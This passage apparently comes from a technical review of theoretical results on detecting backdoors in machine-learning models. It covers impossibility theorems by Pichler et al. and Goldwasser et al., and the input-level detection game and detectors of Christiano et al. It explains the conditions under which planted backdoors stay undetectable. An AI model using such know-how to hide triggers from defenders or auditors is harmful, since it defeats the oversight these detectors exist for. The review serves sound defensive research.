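*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every possible backdoor. The result applies even to detectors that have more information than a real one would, including the full training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible data items is infinite, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing.

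Real images have a finite number of possible values, but the number is enormous. If A is the number of possible images, keeping the error probability down to e requires a training set of at least about

√( βA · ln(1/(2e)) )

images when A is large. Here β sets how much the distributions of clean and poisoned data may overlap, with zero meaning no overlap. A 32 × 32 colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible values. With an overlap of 10% and an error probability of 10%, the required number of training images has about 3,700 digits.

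The theorem allows the clean data to follow any distribution, including ones very different from that of photographs. Pichler and colleagues point out that detection can still work in specific situations. They conclude that every working detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors can exist and that, for certain training methods, even a detector with full access to the network can't find them in a feasible amount of time.

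That result concerns model-level detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input-level detection, where the defender has both a network and the input that might activate its backdoor. They define a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. An attacker who knows the detector chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
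2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The detector gets either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The theorems cover the worst case over input distributions, clean functions and backdoored functions, but not over triggers, because the attacker can't choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the two cases in step 4 look identical, and detection would be impossible.

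The trigger in this game is also a whole input from the ordinary distribution, so a sticker that never appears in ordinary photographs but activates the backdoor on any stop sign doesn't fit the definition. The theorems therefore don't establish a minimum TPR for the image detectors described earlier, most of which have to classify a network without access to a triggered input.

If the detector has unlimited computing time, its best guaranteed chance of winning is about

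max( ½, 1 − c · d · ε )

where c stands for a constant factor and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000, reliable detection requires the backdoor to affect far fewer than one input in 1,000. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect here because the attacker has to use a stranger function to create it.

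The detector in the proof takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority label differs from the suspect function's output, the detector flags the input. The samples have to be small enough that most contain no input on which f and f* differ.

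This procedure can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast detector exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For general Boolean circuits of polynomial size, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no fast detector can do appreciably better than guessing, even though the trigger is random and is given to the detector.

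Christiano and colleagues also show that detection is easier than learning for decision trees, which compute their output through a series of yes-or-no tests. If the tree is small and all inputs are equally likely, few inputs need a long series of tests, but a backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a long series in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. The detector counts the tests and flags the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once. They leave open whether a fast detector exists for general circuits of logarithmic depth.
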